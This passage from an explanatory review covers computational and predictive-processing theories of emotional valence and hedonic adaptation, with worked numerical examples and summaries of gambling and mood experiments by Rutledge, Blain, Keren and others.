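Suppose the student expects to write 10 pages a week and writes 12. Her feeling is +2. If she keeps writing 12 pages a week and her expectation follows the error-correction rule with a learning rate of 0.2, her feeling falls to +1.6 the next week and +1.28 the week after, and it keeps fading. A classmate who also writes 12 pages but expects 20 feels −8. Carver and Scheier saw that people who expect too much of themselves may feel bad most of the time, however fast they progress.

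In 1991 Christopher Hsee and Robert Abelson proposed the velocity relation, in which satisfaction depends on how fast an outcome is changing. If satisfaction depended only on comparison with the past, an employee would still be pleased to earn 500 euros more than she used to. Under the velocity relation, she should also be more satisfied if the increase took six months than if it took three years.

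Both theories can predict a feeling only after someone specifies which goal or outcome matters. Free energy offers a way to avoid this step because it covers all of an agent's sensory input.

### Valence as the fall in free energy

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, define valence as the negative rate of change of free energy over time:

valence = −(change in free energy per unit of time)

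A woman moves to a country whose language she barely speaks. For two months she understands little of what she hears, and then she starts taking classes. Her free energy might go like this:

| Month | Free energy | Valence | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | | |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | neutral |
| 3 | 19 | +1 | hope |
| 4 | 16 | +3 | hope |
| 5 | 10 | +6 | hope |
| 6 | 5 | +5 | happiness |
| 7 | 2 | +3 | happiness |
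| 8 | 1 | +1 | happiness |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | neutral |

Her pleasure fades from month 6 onwards because she has less and less left to learn. By month 9 she follows nearly everything and feels neutral, as she did in month 2, when she followed almost nothing. Joffily and Coricelli accept that valence is neutral whenever free energy is constant, whether the level of surprise is low or high.

The labels in the last column come from the second derivative of free energy, which shows whether the change is speeding up or slowing down.

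| | Change is speeding up | Change is slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy is falling | hope | happiness |
| Free energy is rising | fear | unhappiness |

The idea behind the table is that an agent whose situation is improving faster and faster can look forward to a still better state, while one whose improvement is slowing has already made most of its gains. Relief occurs when free energy stops rising and starts to fall, and disappointment when it stops falling and starts to rise. An agent therefore can't get from a negative emotion to a positive one without passing through relief.

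Philosophers and psychologists usually separate these emotions by how certain a person is. In one of the paper's examples, Lucia is waiting for a train. She hopes it will be on time while she is unsure, and is happy once she knows that it is. Joffily and Coricelli left certainty out of their definitions, then checked whether the emotions would still differ in certainty in a simulation, and they did. When the agent's world was calm, its average uncertainty over 100 runs was 0.68 after the onset of hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. The averages were 1.07 and 0.69 when its world was changing quickly.

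The definition still seems to miss some cases of hope. Someone waiting six weeks for an exam result may hope the whole time, although she learns nothing new and her free energy need not change.

### Why a pay rise should feel bad at first

If reward were just another sensory input, this definition would give a strange account of adaptation, in which an agent suffers equally from a pay rise and a pay cut of the same size and enjoys getting used to either. When errors are normally distributed with a precision of 1, free energy is half the squared error plus a constant. If the reward jumps from 0 to 10, an agent with a learning rate of 0.2 makes errors of 10, 8 and 6.4, so the variable part of its free energy rises from 0 to 50, then falls to 32 and 20.5. Its valence is −50 when the reward arrives, then +18 and +11.5 as it adapts. A fall of the same size gives the same valences because squaring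 removes the sign of the error.

Joffily and Coricelli try to solve this problem by proposing that an agent has free energy at every level of its model, and so has several valences at once. They imagine an old friend, who moved to a distant city years ago, turning up at the door. The visit violates expectations about where the friend is, which is unpleasant at that level, but it fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to people one loves. Similarly, a pay rise would violate the forecast of the next payslip but fulfil a lasting expectation of being secure, whereas a pay cut would violate both. Joffily and Coricelli suspect that the valence people feel comes mostly from the higher levels.

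Some evidence supports the unpleasant part. Van de Cruys cites studies in which people and monkeys first reacted negatively, if only briefly, even to good surprises. But the appeal to levels makes the theory hard to test, because after the event a theorist can usually find some level at which free energy changed in the direction the theory predicts. Joffily and Coricelli reply that a test has to fix the agent's model in advance. Their paper contains only simulations, but they suggest estimating free energy from people's behaviour in a task and correlating its rate of change with the feelings those people report.

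### What the signal is good for

The simulations used a slot machine that paid one dollar or nothing. It paid out half the time for the first 100 plays. Over the next 120 plays, its odds of paying out switched between 90 and 10 per cent every 20 plays, and then the first 100 outcomes repeated in the same order. An agent that assumed fixed odds settled on an estimate of 50 per cent and did not detect any of the switches.

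Joffily and Coricelli then let valence adjust this agent's uncertainty. When its free energy rose, the agent became less sure of its estimate and learned faster from the next outcome, and the reverse happened when its free energy fell. The agent could now follow the switches. So could an agent that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, but it needed three hidden states and three parameters, while the emotional agent needed two of each.

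One of the two parameters is a constant that they call mood. A negative mood keeps the agent slightly underconfident, so it gives more weight to recent outcomes. The agent needed a mood somewhat below zero to track the machine well, and they used −0.13. If people worked like this, a mildly gloomy outlook would be useful in a changeable world, but a very gloomy one would make it hard to tell calm periods from turbulent ones.

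An agent can use the rate of change of free energy to detect when its expectations have gone out of date. Adaptation then has a similar purpose to the one in the economists' models, where a moving reference point keeps a limited signal sensitive. This doesn't show that the signal is a feeling, because the same update rule would work equally well in a thermostat.

Ransom (2020) objects that the theory doesn't explain how emotion affects attention. In predictive processing, attending to something means giving its signals more weight because they are likely to be precise. But emotionally charged things hold people's attention even when people expect the signals to be imprecise, as a half-seen shape on a forest path might. Ransom argues that the rate of change of free energy doesn't explain this, and concludes that minimising prediction error can't account for all of mental life.

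### When steady progress stops pleasing

People walking down a street constantly correct small errors about where their feet are and what is coming next, but hardly any of them feel a thrill. Van de Cruys takes this as a reason to bring back Carver and Scheier's expected rate. People learn how quickly errors normally shrink in a given activity, and emotions arise when errors shrink faster or more slowly than that. As the expected rate catches up with the actual one, a rate of progress that once delighted someone becomes ordinary. In the language example, the woman's pleasure fades because she runs out of things to learn. An expected rate would also make it fade if the language were endless and she learned 500 new words every month.

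Laughter fits this version well. A joke suddenly creates a large error and the expectation that it will be hard to resolve. The punchline then resolves it much faster than expected. Babies enjoy peek-a-boo until they have fully learned that hidden things still exist, because they then have nothing left to learn from the game.

Experimental evidence is thinner. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, which is harder when the word and ink don't match, as when "red" is printed in blue. After seeing a mismatch, people classify negative words faster than positive ones, which suggests that the conflict is slightly unpleasant. Van de Cruys describes a 2014 study by Schouppe and colleagues in which solving a mismatched item led to more positive affect than solving a matching one. A theory based on the size of the error does not easily explain this, because the error is gone in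 both cases. In another experiment he cites, monkeys chose to see a cue that showed early which reward was coming, although their choice did not affect the reward. Their dopamine neurons responded to the information much as they do to juice. Given the evidence that dopamine drives wanting more than liking, this shows that monkeys seek to reduce their uncertainty, but not whether they enjoy it.

Van de Cruys suggests that the rate itself may set a continuous background tone, so that steady progress brings a diffuse sense of wellbeing, while short, intense emotions come from unexpected changes in the rate. If so, only the intense emotions would adapt to steady progress. He also discusses a patient whose epileptic seizures brought on intense bliss and a sense that everything in the world was certain. He takes this to suggest that a lack of prediction error contributes to bliss. But a lack of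 error is a level rather than a rate, and by his own definition a person with no error left to reduce has nothing to enjoy. The patient also compared the experience to an unbroken series of "a-ha" moments, which would fit Van de Cruys's theory better.

### Feeling the expected rate instead of the actual one

In 2020 the philosophers Pablo Fernandez Velasco and Slawa Loev gave the expected rate a different role. They start from a common view in predictive processing, that people are conscious of predictions and not of prediction errors. If one eye sees a house and the other a face, for example, a person sees them alternately, experiencing whichever hypothesis is winning and never the mismatch. If errors are not conscious, neither is the speed at which they shrink. Since valence is conscious, Fernandez Velasco and Loev conclude that it must be a prediction about that speed, so a person feels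 good when she expects her errors to fall and bad when she expects them to rise.

The argument depends on the premise that only predictions are conscious, which is disputed outside predictive processing. But it comes with an example that doesn't rely on this premise. A listener has got used to a pattern in a piece of music when the pattern changes. She expects to predict badly in the short term, which is unpleasant, but if she senses that she is about to grasp the structure of the whole piece, she also has a pleasant expectation on a longer timescale. Much of the tension in music could come from having both expectations at once.

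Carver and Scheier treat feeling as the actual rate of progress minus the expected rate, while Fernandez Velasco and Loev treat feeling as the expected rate itself. The two theories make opposite predictions about adaptation. In the table, the student's progress is the amount by which her error falls each week.

| | Joffily and Coricelli: actual rate | Carver and Scheier: actual minus expected | Fernandez Velasco and Loev: expected rate |
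|---|---|---|---|
| Progress of 3, as expected | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Progress of 3 when she expected 1 | +3 | +2 | +1, rising to +3 as she learns |
| Progress of 1 when she expected 3 | +1 | −2 | +3, falling to +1 as she learns |
| No change, and none expected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Experiments could distinguish between these theories. If people learn a task at a steady pace and know that the pace is steady, their mood should decline on Carver and Scheier's theory but not on the other two. A false promise of rapid progress should make people feel better at first according to Fernandez Velasco and Loev, and worse as soon as they start the task according to Carver and Scheier. People may well react in both ways, enjoying the promise before they start and resenting it afterwards.

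Rival theories tie feeling to predictions about the state of the body, such as heartbeat and blood sugar. Fernandez Velasco and Loev doubt that these predictions alone could explain why a feeling is good or bad. If feeling bad meant predicting that a vital quantity will leave its safe range, and such predictions work as commands to the body, then feeling bad would push the quantity out of range. Their later article *Metacognitive Feelings* treats the two groups of theories as complementary, with the body-based theories describing how people regulate their internal state and the theories based on falling prediction error explaining valence.

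### From moments to moods

If pleasure comes from reducing prediction errors, an agent that wants more pleasure has to keep finding new errors it can reduce. A blank wall doesn't help because there is nothing to learn, and neither does a leaf blowing in the wind, because nobody can learn to predict its movement. *The Feeling of Grip* (Kiverstein, 2019) uses the rate at which free energy falls to explain why play and curiosity feel good in themselves. On this view, people escape adaptation by moving on to new things to learn, like a retired teacher who takes up Italian, then the cello, then bee-keeping.

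In *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being*, Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein (2021) try to explain both momentary happiness and lasting wellbeing through changes in prediction error. Their account of momentary happiness is the familiar one, but they tie lasting wellbeing to how well a person's predictive model regulates her actions. In their view, a person is doing well when her feelings reliably steer her towards things she can manage and away from things she can't, and not when she is stuck in rigid patterns of thought and action.

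Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2020), in *How mood tunes prediction*, describe mood as momentum in reducing expected free energy, which here means uncertainty about what one's actions will lead to. A mood sums up how a person has been faring across everything she does and changes how she expects to fare next. In their example, an applicant's interview for a large grant goes very well, and she starts to live as if the project will happen. When she is rejected, she loses all the possibilities she had started to count on at once. In severe depression, on their account, a person no longer expects anything she does to go well, so no project seems worth starting.

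Momentum of this kind would slow adaptation, because one disappointing week hardly changes a summary of the past year. It would not prevent adaptation, since a summary of changes returns to neutral once the changes stop. Wellbeing as Miller and colleagues understand it could last much longer, because a person can keep a good model of her world for decades. But having a good model is an ability, which a person may have without feeling anything in particular. For it to give her a lasting pleasant feeling, she would have to feel how good her model is, not just how fast it is improving.

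### Valence inferred from confidence

A model that Casper Hesp and colleagues published in 2021 comes close to giving an agent that feeling. Their agent scores each plan by its expected free energy. A plan gets a lower, better score the closer it should bring the agent to its preferred outcomes and the more the agent should learn along the way. The agent gives better plans higher probabilities. How strongly it favours them depends on the expected precision of its action model, which is its confidence that its scores are a good guide to what to do.

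The agent infers its valence from this confidence. It has beliefs about whether it is in a positive or a negative state, just as it has beliefs about where the food is, and high confidence is evidence for the positive state. These beliefs set its confidence at the start of the next trial.

Hesp and colleagues update an agent's confidence using a quantity they call affective charge. With two plans, the charge is the change in the better plan's probability after new evidence, multiplied by the difference between the plans' scores. Suppose the scores are 1 and 3 and the agent at first gives the better plan a probability of 0.88. If the evidence raises this to 0.95, the charge is 0.07 × 2 = +0.14 and the agent grows more confident. If the evidence cuts it to 0.5, the charge is −0.38 × 2 = −0.76 and the agent grows less confident. If the evidence leaves the probability at 0.88, the charge is zero.

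The agent in their simulation was a rat in a T-shaped maze, with food in one arm and a shock in the other. It had time to learn which arm held the food before the two swapped places. On trial 33, the first after the swap, it went where the food had been and got a shock it did not expect at all. Roughly, the rat's inferred valence was negative in the first and third quarters of the trials and positive in the second and fourth.

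Positive valence persisted once the rat had learned where the food was. It lasted through the second quarter, until the shock ended it, and in the fourth quarter it lasted until the simulation stopped. Each of these periods is only about 16 trials, which is too short to show that such a rat would still be in a positive state after ten thousand. But nothing in the model's structure would obviously end that state. The affective charge fades with learning, because evidence that merely confirms a near-certain belief changes the probabilities very little, but confidence stays at the level that earlier charges produced. Hesp and colleagues have in effect combined a change-based signal with a level-based state, and they attach valence to the state.

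In the model of Hesp and colleagues, an agent can therefore learn to predict an outcome without ceasing to enjoy it. A rat that knows its maze perfectly is at its most confident, so it should feel good. On Joffily and Coricelli's theory it would feel neutral, and on Daswani and Leike's its average happiness would be zero. Hesp's model also makes it easier than the other two do to describe a person who feels quietly content in a familiar job, with no surprises from one month to the next.

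### The bad state that never changes

If feeling depends on changes in prediction error, a toothache that stays at the same intensity should stop hurting. Van de Cruys replies that damage to the body never becomes an expected state. This explains why free energy stays high, but not why a steady high level feels bad.

If a man's preferred body temperature is fixed at 37 degrees and his actual temperature falls to 35 and stays there, Joffily and Coricelli's definition implies that he feels bad while it is falling and neutral for as long as it stays at 35. Fixed prior preferences are therefore enough to explain why lasting cold keeps feeling bad if valence is the size of the prediction error, but not if valence is the error's rate of change.

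A better reply also holds the expected rate of progress constant. If the man expects to warm up by half a degree an hour and never revises this, staying at 35 degrees gives him a feeling of 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 every hour for as long as it lasts. Van de Cruys doesn't make this reply, and it fits poorly with his view that people probably learn their expected rates from experience, though he allows that genes may also influence them. Another problem is that a man at a comfortable 37 degrees who expects the same rate of progress also feels −0.5, because he has no error left to reduce. His feeling might be boredom, but being bored at a comfortable temperature is not as bad as having hypothermia.

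The expected rate could instead depend on how much there is to put right. If the man expects a quarter of any gap to close each hour, he feels −0.5 when he is stuck 2 degrees too cold, −1 when he is stuck 4 degrees too cold, and 0 when he is comfortable. These are sensible answers for constant misery and constant comfort, but the theory reaches them by becoming a level-based account. When nothing is changing, his feeling is minus a quarter of the gap, which is simply a measure of how bad his state is.

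Defenders could also deny that bad states are ever constant. A toothache throbs and disrupts one activity after another, so new prediction errors keep appearing. Many pains are like this, but each throb also subsides. If free energy rises by 5 and then falls by 5, the valences are −5 and +5. The sufferer would feel as much relief as pain unless rises in free energy hurt more than equal falls please, as losses hurt more than equal gains please in prospect theory. Joffily and Coricelli's mood constant can keep an agent in a low state indefinitely, and they use it to interpret depression. But the constant is a fixed property of the agent in their model, so it would not drop because someone had lost her job and stayed unemployed, which is the hardest case to dismiss given the panel surveys.

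Fernandez Velasco and Loev's theory has trouble explaining despair. A prisoner who has given up expecting his situation to improve, and doesn't expect it to get worse, has an expected rate of zero, so according to the theory he should feel neutral. But hopelessness is usually among the worst parts of such a life. They considered a simpler theory that would have handled his case, in which valence is the size of the error itself. They rejected it because they thought all mental processing involves some error, so everyone would always feel bad to some degree. A threshold between acceptable and unacceptable amounts of error would fix that, but they thought it made the theory too complicated to count as the simpler option, though the expected rates that have since taken its place are not obviously simpler.

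Hesp's model of a rat has a similar problem, for a different reason. If we replace the food with a mild shock and the original shock with a severe one, so that the two plans score 11 and 13 instead of 1 and 3, the difference between them is still 2. The rat therefore gives the better plan the same probability as before, gets the same affective charge from the same shift in belief, and becomes just as confident. As long as it knows which arm is less painful, it should infer that it is in a positive state, even though it gets a shock on every trial. Daswani and Leike welcomed this kind of indifference to an added constant when they defined happiness. It looks like a mistake in a theory of how an animal feels, because being confident of having chosen the less painful option is some comfort but doesn't make the experience good.

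Level-based models don't have this difficulty. *The Algorithmic Agent Perspective and Computational Neuropsychiatry* models depression and defines valence as the output of an objective function that the agent uses to evaluate its picture of the world. If the picture stays equally bad, so does the valence. The model doesn't need a neutral point, since it treats the difference between "negative" and "less positive" as unimportant. The same is true of the goal-directed model that Hilpert and colleagues published in 2026. Both models need something else to explain why the good feeling from a lasting improvement fades.

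QOSHE's *Comparing Different Ideas About Affect* (2025) reports that psychologists and neuroscientists still have no consensus on affect, and it sorts the predictive theories into the same two groups that Fernandez Velasco and Loev used. An experiment could test the change-based accounts more rigorously than further examples do. Researchers could hold a heated plate against people's skin at one of two steady temperatures, one mildly painful and one strongly painful, until everyone knew what to expect. They would then ask how unpleasant it was. If valence depends only on change, both groups should give the same answer.

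## 2014 to the present: experiments on momentary happiness

Most experiments on these theories have used money, because the experimenter can state exactly what a gamble is worth before it pays out. Researchers then know what each person has reason to expect, which they mostly could not learn from the panel surveys.

Most later work builds on a 2014 experiment reported in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues had 26 people gamble in a brain scanner. Each person started with £20 and made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. In one such choice, they could gamble on an even chance of winning 65 pence or losing 36, or decline and neither win nor lose anything. When they gambled, they waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, they rated how happy they were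 at that moment by moving a cursor along a line.

The researchers explained the ratings with this equation:

happiness = baseline + w₁ × recent certain rewards + w₂ × recent expected values + w₃ × recent prediction errors

The prediction is the gamble's expected value, which is the average of its two outcomes. Recent events count for more than older ones because each event's effect is multiplied by a forgetting factor on every further trial. This factor averaged 0.61, so only 8 per cent of the effect was left after five trials. The equation accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a typical person's ratings.

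All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. Daswani and Leike, who got data from Rutledge for their own analysis, give the weights as 0.52 for certain rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.80 for errors, in standard deviations of a person's ratings. If these are weights per pound, single events have the following immediate effects:

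| Event | Effect on happiness |
|---|---|
| Takes a certain £1 | +0.52 |
| Gambles on £2 or nothing, wins £2 | 0.35 + 0.80 = +1.15 |
| Gambles on £2 or nothing, gets nothing | 0.35 − 0.80 = −0.45 |
| Gambles on losing £2 or nothing, loses nothing | −0.35 + 0.80 = +0.45 |

When people get nothing, they report feeling worse if they could have won £2 and better if they could have lost £2. Because the outcomes were random, this is good evidence that the comparison itself changes how people say they feel.

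Rutledge and colleagues also ran a version in which they hid the results of half the chosen gambles, showing only the message "outcome added to total". People were still happier after choosing a gamble with a higher expected value, even if they never learned the result. An equation with prediction errors fitted these data somewhat better than one that used the rewards from gambles instead, explaining a median of 43 per cent of the variation, compared with 39 per cent.

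Researchers tested the equation on a much larger sample using a smartphone game. The 18,420 unpaid players each made 30 choices for points and rated their happiness 12 times. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups. All three weights were positive in every group, and the error weight exceeded the expected-value weight in all but one. The pattern also appeared when the researchers used only one rating from each player, given after the first two or three choices.

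### Do expected rewards stop mattering?

The weights on certain rewards and expected values are positive, so expectation does not cancel reward completely. A person who received a certain £1 on every trial would settle at 0.52 / (1 − 0.61) = 1.33 standard deviations above her baseline. For gambles, the weight on expected value is 0.35 / 0.80 = 0.44 times the weight on prediction error, so a pleasure that people had to learn to expect would fade to 44 per cent of its initial strength.

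The equation contains no such learning. It uses the expected value of the gamble shown on the screen in each trial, so if the gambles became £1 better on average, it would predict a permanent rise in happiness. Rutledge and colleagues point out that their task never changed in this way. They suggest that in a changing world people would keep updating their estimates, which would produce a hedonic treadmill.

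A change-based theory can also explain the positive weights. Under temporal-difference learning, the player has one prediction error when the offer appears and another when the gamble pays out. The choices varied at random, but the average offer hardly changed during the task, so it would have become part of the baseline. On this reading, a certain £1 pleases because it is better than the average offer, and the pleasure would fade if every offer were that good.

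The simplest version of this explanation predicts equal weights for all three terms, since good news worth a pound should have the same effect whenever it arrives. But the weight on expected value is only 44 per cent of the weight on errors. Forgetting doesn't account for the difference. The offer comes before the result, but in the same trial, and even a whole trial of forgetting only reduces an effect to 61 per cent. Perhaps people care less about the prospect of money than about getting it.

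*Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* supports the change-based reading. Its experiment modified an earlier task to account for prediction errors over whole blocks of trials as well as on single trials. Prediction errors affected people's feelings, while expectations and outcomes in themselves had negligible effects. If that result holds up, the positive weight on expected value in other studies may come from prediction errors that their equations left out.

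In a 2014 experiment, participants started with £20 and ended with £28.51 on average, yet their happiness did not rise. It went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change that could be due to chance. Their total wealth grew during the task, but the amount they could expect to win on each trial stayed much the same, so the result is not a hedonic treadmill, though it looks like one. An employee who saves part of a fixed salary also gets richer every month, without having a pay rise to adapt to. Mood also tends to drift downwards during long, repetitive tasks, which could hide a small benefit from the money.

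### Why reward alone fits almost as well

Daswani and Leike used the smartphone data to test their own definition of happiness. They excluded 762 players whose ratings never changed, which left 17,658. Their model assumes that a player forecasts future rewards from the average of the outcomes so far, and correctly works out what the current choice is worth. They then correlated its predictions with each player's ratings:

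| Model | Mean correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Daswani and Leike's prediction error | 0.56 |
| The same, with losses weighing more than gains | 0.60 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' equation | 0.60 |
| Reward alone | 0.59 |

The reward-only model includes no expectations, yet it performed within a few hundredths of the others. Daswani and Leike call the result inconclusive and explain why they expected it. The average trial was worth 5.5 points, while a player could win or lose up to 220 on a single trial. With an expectation so close to zero, the prediction error is nearly the same as the reward.

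A higher average alone would not have helped much. Subtracting the same number from every reward doesn't change the correlation between rewards and ratings, so a constant expectation, even one of 100 points, would be undetectable. To separate the theories, an experiment has to vary the expectation while holding the reward constant, or the reverse. The game did this only through differences between gambles, and each player gave just 11 usable ratings.

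The players may also have understood the question differently, with some reporting how they felt about the last result and others how the whole game was going. When Daswani and Leike fitted a separate discount factor for past events to each player, most of the factors were close to 0 or 1.

### When people have to learn the odds

In the gambling task, people were shown the odds, whereas adaptation is supposed to depend on learned expectations. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) therefore had 75 people bet on races between two cars without telling them each car's chance of winning. In the stable task, the better car won 80 per cent of the time. In the volatile task, the cars swapped roles every 20 races. People could see the prize for each car, but the prizes changed at random and so didn't help them learn which car was more likely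 to win.

This design separates two kinds of error. Suppose a player thinks her car has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and it wins. Her probability error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whatever the prize. Her reward prediction error is 40 − 32 = 8 points if the prize is 40 and 10 − 8 = 2 points if it is 10. If happiness followed the reward prediction error, the bigger prize would please her four times as much.

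Errors about probability explained more of the variation in happiness ratings than reward errors did, by 50 per cent to 38 in the stable task and 44 to 39 in the volatile task. Yet players still considered the prizes when choosing, and mostly picked the car with the worse odds when its prize made it the better bet. The size of a prize therefore influenced what people chose more than how happy they were after winning it, which resembles the difference between wanting and liking.

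The best version of this model also gave a positive weight to the expected probability of winning. The weights were 0.74 for the expected probability and 1.32 for the error in the stable task, and 0.94 and 1.14 in the volatile one. The model measures the expected probability from a midpoint of 0.5, so a win has these effects, relative to the model's constant term:

| Chance the player gave her car | Stable task | Volatile task |
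|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | +0.66 | +0.57 |
| 80 per cent | +0.49 | +0.51 |
| 100 per cent | +0.37 | +0.47 |

A fully expected win had more than half the effect on happiness of a win at even odds in the stable task, and about four fifths in the volatile one. The players learned their expectations from experience, so this result bears more directly on adaptation than the positive weights from 2014 do. But they had only 80 races to get used to winning.

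The evidence that expectation plays any role in this experiment is weaker than the table suggests. With equal weights, the expectation would cancel out and leave only a record of recent wins. Blain and Rutledge tested a similar model without expectations, which had one weight for wins and another for losses. It explained 57 per cent of the variation in the stable task and 63 per cent in the volatile task, compared with 58 and 62 per cent for the model with probabilities. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, the model with probabilities did better by 34 points in the stable task, and the simpler model did better by 35 in the volatile task. The paper's title says that happiness depends on learning, but happiness in these tasks may simply depend on winning.

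The simpler model's two weights may still reflect expectations. Losses affected happiness more than wins, and the gap was larger in the stable task, where players won 81 per cent of races, than in the volatile one, where they won 63 per cent. A loss should be more surprising to someone who usually wins. In the stable task, the part of the happiness ratings that the simpler model left unexplained was also slightly lower when players had thought a win more likely. This would fit with expectation reducing the pleasure of a win, but the correlation was only −0.06.

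The players' average learning rate was 0.16 in the stable task and 0.47 in the volatile task, but the forgetting factor for happiness was about the same in both, at 0.59 and 0.63. People whose learning sped up more did not show a larger change in the forgetting factor. If feelings faded because expectations caught up, faster learning should have made them fade faster. The forgetting factor therefore seems to measure how long people dwell on a past event rather than how they adapt to a continuing one.

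### The weight of early events

Keren, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *The temporal representation of experience in subjective mood*, questioned whether recent events affect mood most. In their model, a person expects each trial to match the average of all her previous outcomes, and her mood depends on the sum of these expectations and on prediction errors. The first outcome is part of every later average, so it keeps contributing. Without forgetting, the first outcome has a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 2.08 in the expectations up to the fifth trial, while the fourth outcome has a weight of only 1/4.

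They compared this "primacy" model with the 2014 equation and several variants of it, using each model to predict a person's next rating from the earlier ones. The primacy model did better in every group they tested, including depressed adolescents. Its advantage was small when outcomes were randomly ordered (a median squared error of 0.0165 against 0.0171) and larger when a program adjusted the game to push each player's mood up, then down, then up again (0.0137 against 0.0160).

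Keren and colleagues warn against concluding that early events matter more overall, because recent outcomes still affect mood through prediction errors. They add that a mathematically equivalent model might support a different interpretation.

For adaptation, the most interesting result is that the primacy model gave expectation a larger weight than prediction error. If a reward suddenly rises and stays high, the increase is at first all prediction error and later all expectation, so with these weights the feeling should grow as the person gets used to the reward. The 2014 weights imply that the feeling should partly fade instead. However, the primacy model defines expectation as the average of past outcomes, while the 2014 model defines it as the value of the current gamble. Neither study held a higher reward steady for long enough to test which prediction was right.

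### Mood as momentum

In 2016, Eran Eldar and colleagues proposed that mood represents momentum, meaning whether rewards are getting more or less plentiful. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues, 2026) describes such models, in which prediction errors push mood up or down and, in some versions, mood also changes how good the next outcome seems. This can be useful when rewards rise and fall together. In early spring, someone who finds fruit on one tree can expect the other trees to bear fruit soon, and a good mood raises her expectations before she has checked them all.

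The same mechanism can make adaptation overshoot. Suppose a reward jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, and each unit of mood makes the reward seem one unit larger. At each step, mood moves a fifth of the way towards the latest prediction error, and expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the apparent reward.

| Step | Apparent reward | Expectation after | Mood after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | +2 |
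| 6 | 16.1 | 10.6 | +6.2 |
| 12 | 13.8 | 13.8 | +3.1 |
| 17 | 10.3 | 12.1 | −0.2 |
| 22 | 8.6 | 10.0 | −1.5 |

The agent's good mood raises its expected reward to almost 14. When the mood fades, a reward of 10 falls short of that expectation, and for a while the agent's mood is lower than it was before the improvement. Mood eventually settles at zero, so this is a change-based account despite the temporary dip.

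The evidence for this feedback is mixed. Carrillo and colleagues tested 163 healthy volunteers, most of them twice, two weeks apart. The participants played a lottery, answered quiz questions or solved puzzles, and rated their mood after every trial. The best-fitting model included an effect of mood on how good outcomes seemed. But the effect averaged about zero across people, and a person's score in the first session did not reliably predict their score in the second. Simulations also showed that the effect would be hard to estimate accurately even if the model were true.

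The winning model had no term for expected value. For the quiz and the puzzles, the researchers had to estimate expectations indirectly, from how many other people had answered a question correctly or from how confident the participant felt, so they may have missed an effect. In the lottery, they could calculate the expected value exactly, and they still found no sign that a different model suited that task. Recent results were also less strongly correlated with mood in the lottery (0.08) than in the quiz (0.21) or the puzzles (0.24), perhaps because people react more to outcomes they think they have earned.

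Carrillo and colleagues also describe a recent model of their own in which the net benefit of actions drives mood directly. Mood settles at a level that reflects how rewarding the world is, and it stays high if the world stays rewarding. It serves much the same purpose as in the momentum model, since an agent can use it to judge whether effort is likely to be rewarded. Mood can therefore be useful without returning to neutral.

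### Exam marks

William Villano and colleagues (2020) studied how university students felt when they received their marks, which matter more to them than a few pounds in a laboratory. According to the review *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, the students' feelings depended more on how far a mark differed from what they had expected than on the mark itself. Marks below expectation also had a stronger effect than marks above it.

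This extends the laboratory result to students' marks, which matter to people and vary widely enough to make expectation and outcome easy to tell apart. The result still concerns only how people feel when they get the news. A student who learns to expect top marks might enjoy each new one less but still be glad all year that she is doing well.

*Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) reports that a later study by Villano's group found that students revised their expectations more readily after good surprises than after bad ones. If feeling follows prediction error, these students should get used to success faster than to failure. For example, with a learning rate of 0.3 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones, the pleasure of a lasting improvement would halve in about two exams, while the disappointment of a lasting decline would take six or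 seven to halve.

They would also feel worse on average. Suppose a student's marks are equally likely to be 50 or 60. With these two learning rates, her expectation settles around 57.5, where the upward and downward corrections balance. Her true average is 55, so she is disappointed by 2.5 marks on average for as long as she learns this way. This makes it harder to explain with prediction errors alone why most people feel better than neutral most of the time.

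### Depression and the baseline

Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested whether prediction errors affect happiness less in depressed people. They studied 54 depressed people and 20 controls in the laboratory, and 1,833 people by smartphone, who also filled in a depression questionnaire. The effect was not weaker in more depressed people in either sample, and in the smartphone sample it was very slightly stronger. But the baseline term was lower in people with more severe symptoms, with a correlation of −0.54 on one laboratory measure and −0.30 in the smartphone sample.

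Other studies have also linked depressive symptoms to a lower baseline. In Blain and Rutledge's races, people with more depressive symptoms had a lower baseline in the volatile task but not in the stable one. In *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) found a correlation of −0.34 between the baseline and current symptoms. The emotional tone of what people wrote about their lives predicted how their symptoms would change over the next three weeks, but the baseline did not.

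The finding about prediction errors may need revising. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that depressed people are often also anxious, and that the two conditions might have opposite effects. In five experiments with 2,043 people, the researchers used questionnaires to separate the symptoms depression and anxiety share from those specific to each. Symptoms specific to depression, such as a lack of positive feeling, went with a weaker reaction to prediction errors. Symptoms specific to anxiety went with a stronger reaction, though this showed clearly only when the researchers pooled their non-clinical samples. Distress common to both conditions went with a lower baseline.

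The depression result also held in 116 patients with mood and anxiety disorders, with a correlation of −0.22. So the earlier studies may have found no effect because the effects of depression and anxiety cancelled each other out. But the correlations are small, and a person's distress still seems to show mainly in the baseline.

This is awkward for theories that identify feeling with prediction error, because they don't explain the baseline. A level-based theory would predict a lower baseline in someone who has been out of work for a year, but the equation would give her the same low baseline if she had always been gloomy.

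### From minutes to years

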